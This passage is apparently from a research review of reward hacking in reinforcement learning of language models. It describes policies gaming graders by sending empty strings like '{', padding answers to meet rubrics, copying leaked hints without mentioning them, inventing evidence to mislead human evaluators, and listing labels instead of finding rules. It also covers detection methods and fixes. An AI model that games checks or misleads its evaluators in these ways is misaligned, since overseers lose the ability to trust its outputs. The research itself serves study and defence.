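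The judge's prompt demanded a bare yes or no, which left no room to work out a hard competition problem, yet the judge accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME problems. It may simply have matched each question to a fitting reference answer and ignored the empty response, without solving the problem. Pairing empty responses with wrong reference answers would help to separate these two explanations, since a judge that solved the question should reject more of them. Neither explains why the large judge still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, when it was not given the question.

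Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect of size also depends on the prompt. They tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 mathematics problems. Their prompt for general models left out the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the empty or manipulative answers on average, the lowest rate among the Qwen2.5 models they tested, while the version with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 6.2%.

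Removing the question is still not a dependable defence. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used the same prompt with Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. In Zhao and colleagues' test without the question, the same model accepted it on at most 12.1% of any dataset. One difference is that the first prompt let the model reason before its verdict. Reasoning can raise acceptance. When Zhao and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reason and took the majority of five verdicts, its average acceptance rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. For the 72B model, the same change cut acceptance on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%.

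A judge also can't grade some answers without seeing the question. If the reference answer is "B" and the response spells out the option in words, the judge needs the list of options to tell whether they match.

### A judge retrained on opening sentences

Zhao and colleagues also built a more robust judge. They started with the 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 GPT-4o-mini responses cut off after the first sentence, which is typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all the truncated responses incorrect and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data.

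The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and 2.9% and 5.4% at worst. None of the ten was in the added training data. The judges did not become noticeably stricter with real answers; the smaller one scored 94.5% on VerifyBench.

The extra data account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, trained without them, already accepted only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model it was built from. The labels in the original 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that the collapsed policy had exploited. Its verdicts on ordinary responses were evidently good enough to train a judge that was much harder to exploit.

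All these tests were run offline on a fixed list of responses. Zhao and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run with a Master-RM as the reward, so it is unknown whether a policy would find some other response that the Master-RM wrongly accepts. The added examples all resemble the beginning of a solution, so there is less reason to expect a Master-RM to resist an invented justification, or the headings and "Key context" sections in Su's run.

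### A verifier that drifted from its oracle

In the second case, the grader was a small verifier trained to grade answers. Huang and colleagues wanted to recover the correct answers that rule checkers reject, so they built a hybrid grader. A rule checker checks each answer first, and a language model then checks only the rejected answers. An answer earns the reward if either accepts it.

Researchers made the verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts. The model had judged answers to 1,000 questions, several times each, and the researchers kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rule checker had rejected, the share of right answers that the verifier accepted rose from 49% to 62% after fine-tuning, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

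They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated responses from the current policy and had GPT-4o score them. They tracked this oracle reward alongside the training reward. Chance alone can move an average over 1,000 responses by about three percentage points, so a large and growing gap between the two rewards means that the policy is exploiting the grader.

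The two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, while the oracle reward eventually fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The rewards stayed close throughout when the rule checker was used alone or with the original DeepSeek model as the second stage.

Most of the responses behind the surge were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. The verifier's written reasoning shows how it went wrong. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the response was "{". The verifier filled in the number from the reference, treated the response as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. In another example, it copied out the random characters and judged them mathematically equivalent to 2039191.

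The rule checker in front offered no protection. It correctly rejected "{", but a rejection only passed the response on to the verifier.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The training reward diverged from the oracle at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified, where the gap reached roughly 0.2. The table gives benchmark scores for the best checkpoint of each run. The mathematics rows show averages over six benchmarks, and the science row shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

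| Training questions | Before training | Rule checker only | Rule checker and General-Verifier | Rule checker and exploited verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the untrained DeepSeek model did best, at 57.3. A second stage can therefore help, but the exploited verifier removed most of the benefit on DeepScaleR and lowered scores on the other two sets. These scores come from the best checkpoints, so they don't reflect the final collapse.

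The training reward gave a false impression of progress, but the benchmark scores did not jump as they had in Su's run. Huang and colleagues scored the mathematics benchmarks with a separate evaluation script, so a policy that wrote "{" gained nothing on them.

### How far to trust an oracle

GPT-4o was a good oracle here because it rejected what the verifier accepted. But Zhao and colleagues point out that GPT-4o can also be fooled. In their tests, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 42.6% of MATH problems. If the policy had settled on that sentence instead of "{", GPT-4o might have accepted many of the empty answers too, and the gap would have looked smaller. An oracle helps only where its errors differ from the training grader's, so a stronger model from the same family, or the same model with a longer prompt, may be a poor choice.

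An exact oracle avoids the difficulty, but few tasks allow one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task outside question answering that does. They trained models with about four billion parameters to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features that decided it. A program can list every smallest set of features that is enough to fix the decision, so it can score each explanation exactly.

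One deliberately flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite almost every feature, and in one explanation it named eight where three would have been enough. On held-out cases, the flawed grader's score ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors in reading off the cited features weakened the training signal but did not lead to padding.

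### Answer length and divergence as warning signs

Both warning signs in Zhao and colleagues' run, the collapse in length and the surge in KL divergence, are very easy to record. Using an oracle takes more work because someone has to run a second grader.

Response length is informative only if one watches for both decreases and increases. Responses shrank to a few words in Zhao and colleagues' run and grew much longer in Su's. In Huang and colleagues' run, the policy produced both a single symbol and long gibberish, whose lengths could partly cancel out in an average. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the word count stayed unremarkable while the number of cited features climbed, so a length-based alarm would have missed the exploit. A change in length can also accompany better answers.

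Divergence is more general because it rises with any large change in what the policy writes. But it measures the size of the change, not whether the change is good, so it also rises during successful training. Citation padding might well have raised it only slightly. Many runs, including those of Huang and colleagues, use no KL penalty, but developers can still measure the divergence. A sudden change in either quantity is a good reason to read twenty responses, which would have exposed the exploit in both runs with empty answers.

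### An exploit in search tasks

The same weakness has appeared in the training of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark set in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. In its search tasks, the agent may look up anything, and the verifier checks only the final answer message, using an LLM judge for the wording. When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward, the policy learned to send meaningless text that resembled program code, and the judge accepted it. They added a check on the style of the message, identical for every task, and report that this stopped the exploit. *ARE* (2025), a report on the benchmark's software, had already described the exploit and the repair. The published verifier agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, but these came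 from running various models on the benchmark, so they do not measure how reliable the verifier remains under further training. Froger and colleagues also note that their automatic tests of the verifier catch only the behaviour they anticipated.

### Why a more accurate verifier can be a worse reward

Huang and colleagues' verifier beat the model it came from on the fixed test, yet the policy exploited the verifier but not the original model. The test missed this weakness partly because such tests use answers from ordinary models, which hardly ever answer with just a bracket. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, only 19 of 174,760 responses from an untrained policy fell into any of 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Accepting all 19 would lower a grader's accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points, but training can make such answers common.

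The fine-tuning may also have made the verifier too likely to accept wrong answers. Its examples rewarded it for recognising right answers in unusual forms, and nothing in their description suggests that they included nonsense answers. A verifier trained this way might then treat a bracket as an unusual way of writing 0.3.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared the same two graders again, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and starting each pair of runs from the same model. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three. Huang and colleagues had guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the original, but the original's lower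 acceptance rate is a simpler explanation. In the new comparison, the researchers had first taught the policy to write answers like "{" occasionally, so the results do not show how Huang and colleagues' policy found them.

Neither study proves that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two graders also had different prompts. Only the fine-tuned verifier saw the question, and the original's prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can raise the acceptance of empty responses from almost none to most of them, so the prompt could account for some or all of the difference. Running each grader with the other's prompt would settle this without any training.

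A trained verifier can be robust. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550. They suggest that a misleading response has more chances to influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave bare verdicts in Zhao and colleagues' tests and accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Multi-sub RM and xVerify, which resisted well, were both trained on labelled verdicts and answer directly, so the combination may help. The evidence comes from one training run and a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

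Newer judges can also accept empty answers, so they still need to be checked. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also used the same prompt to test two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never accepted it.

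## Long answers graded by rubric

When developers use rubrics to train models on long medical and scientific answers, false gains can follow real ones. Unlike Su's policy, the policies in the main rubric experiments actually improved at first. Later, the training judge's scores kept rising, but stronger judges' scores did not.

### From criteria to a reward

A rubric gives each criterion a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the verdict is $g_k$ (1 for met, 0 for not met), the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

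$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some rubrics also list undesirable features, and the answer earns their weight by avoiding them.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria:

- tells the user to call an ambulance (weight 5);
- names at least three warning signs of a heart attack (weight 3);
- explains why the user should not drive to hospital (weight 2).

Suppose an answer recommends calling an ambulance, names two warning signs, and advises against driving but doesn't explain why. It meets only the ambulance criterion, so it should get 0.5. A lenient judge might credit all three criteria and give it 1.0, while a more careful judge would withhold the five undeserved points. But if the answer also recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, no judge following this rubric could deduct anything for it.

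### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically written collection. For each subject, they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

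A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics but took no part in training. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's must therefore come from how the judge and the panel applied the criteria. Three models from different companies are less likely to make the same grading errors as the judge than a single reference model is.

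When grading the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. Most of these errors gave undeserved credit, which happened in 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of all its science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel on about 8% of criteria in each subject.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 held-out questions and picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

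$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions. $N_t$ is 1 if the credit is new at test $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if every panel member rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and every panel member rejects the credit for 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
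|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical judge, the rates for larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting rate need not reflect any exploitation. The panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the medical rubric weight, so a judge that wrongly credits 10% of all criteria would be wrong in roughly a third of the credits it gives, even without exploitation. The rate can also rise just because real improvement has stopped, leaving mostly errors and chance differences among the new credits.

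The rewards are therefore better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, so the early gain was at least partly real. The panel's reward then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the judge's reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models explain and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a mere mention of the topic, in place of a specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have written more and more text that came close to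 meeting the criteria, rather than relying on a single trick like "{".

### How far to trust the panel

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on met and unmet criteria, out of 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

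By this measure, the strong judge was as good as the models checking it. The panel rejected 15–28% of the new credits in the strong judge's runs, so some of those credits may have been deserved. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is better supported, because GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, also did worse when compared with the experts' labels. But the experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, and nobody has checked the panel against experts on answers from a policy that had learned to exploit a judge.

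A policy can also fool a stronger grader that it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the judges did reason, the policy learned outputs that also fooled the separate "gold" judge, whose scores would have wrongly shown progress. The policy also reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model.

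### Two judges on the same benchmark

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

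The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it then lost 25% of its gain, but by their scores it lost about 19% (1.5 of 7.8 points). They say the other policy improved through the final checkpoint, although it levelled off after step 350. The weak-judge policy's late decline is small, and they trained each combination only once, but the panel's grades show a similar decline.

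HealthBench did not show a false jump here, because the training judge did not grade it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* what scores that judge would have given. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the trained model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

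The score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy rose to 72%, while the score Claude gave it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%. Part of the difference comes from GPT-4o-mini being a more lenient grader, since the two scores were already 29 points apart before the gap widened to 44. But a developer who used GPT-4o-mini for both training and testing would have seen a high and rising score on held-out questions while the policy was getting worse. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

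Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no criterion always counted toward it. This helped somewhat. With half the criteria left out, Claude's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have worked better, but finding the peak required a judge that costs 20 times as much.

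Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the stopping point without another judge. At each checkpoint the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. In all four runs this measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reward's peak.

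In the same test, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 on the medical questions when its prompt included the rubric. This was about twice the best reward achieved by training with the weak judge without the rubric in the prompt. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so training on rubrics may largely teach a policy to predict what a grader will check for.

### When the rubric leaves things out

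To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

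| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Inclusion criteria, which reward an answer for having a particular fact, disclaimer or style, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria for which the judge checks for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the other criteria than before. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

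The longer answers contained more false claims. But when the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given question, the proportion of its claims that were false barely changed, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the larger number of claims.

However, the instructions for the judges without the rubric favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. They told the judges to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient who wants a thorough answer might judge differently. But all three judges also rated the trained policy's answers as less factually correct, which is harder to explain as a matter of preference. Having doctors compare the same pairs would be a better test than using more language models.

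The result was much milder on HealthBench questions. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in 407 of the 718 comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A likely reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues call the result consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, but that balance cannot explain the milder ratings because neither the training nor these judges used those rubrics.

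A stronger judge still roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions, and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 on science questions. Better rubrics are needed to reduce the remaining loss. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for those trained on rubrics written with them. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

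### Judges with a planted preference

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias to the reward at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. One judge graded each answer normally. A second judge checked for a single feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had it. The normal grade served as the estimate of the true reward.

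They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most frequent result. The table also gives the full range in brackets.

| Planted preference | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
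| Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Warm closing phrases | never | 68 (68–79) |
| A three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | never |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |

The favoured words were forms of "empower" on VerInstruct and closings like "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. Policies tended to exploit a preference sooner if good answers already contained the feature early in training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the two cases without hacking, and that the policy might have found it with more training.

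The layout was also hard for this small model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. That probably explains why the layout spread slowly after the policy had found it, while every other exploited feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps.

The model began exploiting the bonus for self-praise late, but this exploit lowered its final score the most. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. With the other two biases the model exploited, it ended at 43.2 and 44.4.

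The damage did not show on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features.

They also built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing the training logs. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the normal grade or the planted bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. The better of two versions flagged all six hacked runs and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. It cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed three of the six.

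The agent did not always identify the right cause. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, for example, it reported padding with commentary. All six runs also contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias would be a natural place to start measuring this. A planted bias is also easier to detect than GPT-4o-mini's tendency to credit half-met criteria, which leaves no telltale phrase to search for.

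### Human evaluators

Before these rubric experiments, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, and reduced each question to two options. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, had to choose one and argue for it. They trained it with PPO in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other, more general one from user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots.

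They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering. Each person received the passage, the question and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage.

| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on passage questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
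| Trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The policy's accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The policy had invented evidence before training too, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the policy's arguments no longer switched sides halfway. One argument about academic publishing cited made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. This resembles the invented "Key context" sections in Su's run.

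For a time, other researchers cited the study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true to it. The policy received only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases had too little information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

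They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. They say this run showed no reward hacking because accuracy did not fall, but a rising reward with flat accuracy would still count under the broader definition.

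Wen's team defend the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check it. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model a hurried evaluator, but that doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read it.

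Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the other reward model, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the policies Wen's team trained. It is much weaker evidence about policies that can find the right answer. Because most of the passage was missing, the policy could seldom know the answer, much like a small model asked about obscure facts on SimpleQA. Training could therefore mainly improve how convincing its answers sounded.

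## Shortcuts that earn the reward without solving the question

A grader can work as its designers intended and still reward a policy that has not solved the question. If the prompt contains the answer, for example, the policy can copy it, and a rule checker will correctly mark it as matching the reference answer. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the true reward is supposed to measure. Copying is enough for a developer who cares only about correct answers, but the policy may fail when prompts no longer contain them.

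### Hints in the prompt

Researchers study this behaviour by planting hints. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* describes an experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and general subjects. Half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and only that option earned the reward. On the other half, only the correct answer earned it. One question asks what a substitute batter is called in baseball. The correct option is C, pinch hitter, but a block of metadata in the prompt lists the answer as A, between the date of the last update and a success rate. The researchers used six types of hint and trained the model three times with each.

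Because the hints were wrong, the researchers could tell from a policy's answers when it was following them. They had GPT-5 check whether the written reasoning clearly expressed an intention to use the hint. Policies that often followed the hints mentioned them inconsistently, and usually only in passing. The untrained model already had a strong habit of pointing out hints, whether or not it followed them, so a model without that habit might mention them even less.

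The policy could leave the hint out of its reasoning because copying a letter takes no working out. The researchers chose their tasks for this reason, and they don't claim that the result applies to complicated exploits that a model has to plan in writing.

The researchers also tried to raise the reward without changing the model's weights, by having a second language model repeatedly rewrite its instructions. When the new instructions made the model follow the hints, those instructions usually described the trick in plain words, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour and raised the true reward. In most of these runs, the researchers had told the second model to look for exploits. A developer could use the same method to search a training set for leaked answers before reinforcement learning begins.

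A leaked answer in a real dataset is more likely to be right than wrong, and when it is right, a policy that copies it gives the same final answer as one that solves the problem. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) simulated such a leak by putting the correct answer to each mathematics problem before the question, disguised as the problem's ID. To test whether the trained policy used the ID, they replaced it with a wrong number, which shouldn't change the answer of a policy that solves the problem. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, had learned to copy the ID and failed when they removed or changed it.

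One problem is to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf so that the two Chinese books are adjacent, the two English books are adjacent, and no two of the three mathematics books are adjacent. The policy's reasoning ends with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is actually 96, but 48 is the correct answer and was in the prompt. A rule checker accepts this response, and a person skimming it probably would too.

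Making the hint harder to use only delayed the exploit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the hint "12" with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, a larger policy took more training steps to learn to exploit it but eventually earned nearly the full reward.

### Answering before reasoning

Multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts even when no answer has leaked, because the correct answer is always among the options. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical board exams. The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and the letter of its answer between another. A rule-based checker gave a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

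Zhang and colleagues divide the training into six stages. The policy first ignored the format, then followed it at great length, and then became more concise. In the fourth stage, it began its reasoning with a sentence like "The correct answer is C", explained the choice afterwards, and wrote much less. In the fifth, it put its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag and left only the conclusion inside the tags. In the last stage, the reasoning moved back inside the tags and was shorter, though some responses still had the earlier problems.

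When early answers were penalised, the policy switched to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. In a separate experiment, penalising wrong answers made the behaviour more common and slightly lowered accuracy. A larger model with seven billion parameters behaved similarly.

Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is unclear how it would have increased the reward. The checker used only the letter, so an answer given first earned no more than the same answer given last. Perhaps reasoning did little to help such a small model choose the right option, so training did little to preserve it. The run also penalised drift from the starting model at every token, which could have favoured shorter responses. *Med-RLVR* does not report how many responses gave the answer first, so it is hard to judge how much this mattered.

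The gain in accuracy seems to be real. On MedQA the policy did about as well as a model fine-tuned to give the answers directly, and on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro it did about eight points better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the reasoning the policy had learned. But a language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped to choose it. Forcing the trained policy to answer immediately would show how much of the advantage depends on reasoning.

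### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A shortcut of this kind can greatly inflate scores on logic puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be correct, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and checks that every label comes out right, instead of comparing the rule with a reference answer.

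A model can pass this check by writing "train0 is eastbound", "train1 is eastbound" and so on, without finding any rule. The labels are all correct, but the list would be useless for a new train.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by checking the same output against an equivalent restatement of the puzzle. They give every train and car a new name and leave the colours, lengths and other attributes alone. If $B$ is the description of the trains, $E$ the labels and $\Phi$ the renaming, an output $H$ is a shortcut when

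$$H \text{ passes on } (B, E) \quad \text{but fails on } (\Phi(B), \Phi(E))$$

The rule about red cars works on both versions. The list fails on the second version, which has no train called train0. The test doesn't require the model's reasoning or a second response, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

It also catches lists that look like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other individually named cars, which only picks out particular trains by their parts.

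The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column, the sum of the two before it, is the score the original checker would have produced.

| Model | Solved under both names | Passed only with the original names | Score from the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
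| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5 chat | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of these puzzles but would have ranked first with a score of 77%. A glance at its answers would have revealed the problem, but no statistical test on the scores would have.

Helff and colleagues write that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classify as trained without it took the shortcut in any of the 1,000 puzzles. But OpenAI does not publish its training methods in full, so the researchers had to presume which of its models used RLVR. Two OLMo-3 models, whose training is public, were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts. So RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, although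 more of it may make them more likely.

Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects. In the run with the original checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with renaming, the gap stayed close to zero. The two runs differed only in the reward, so the weak checker very probably caused the shortcut, though repeating the experiment with other random seeds would make this more certain.

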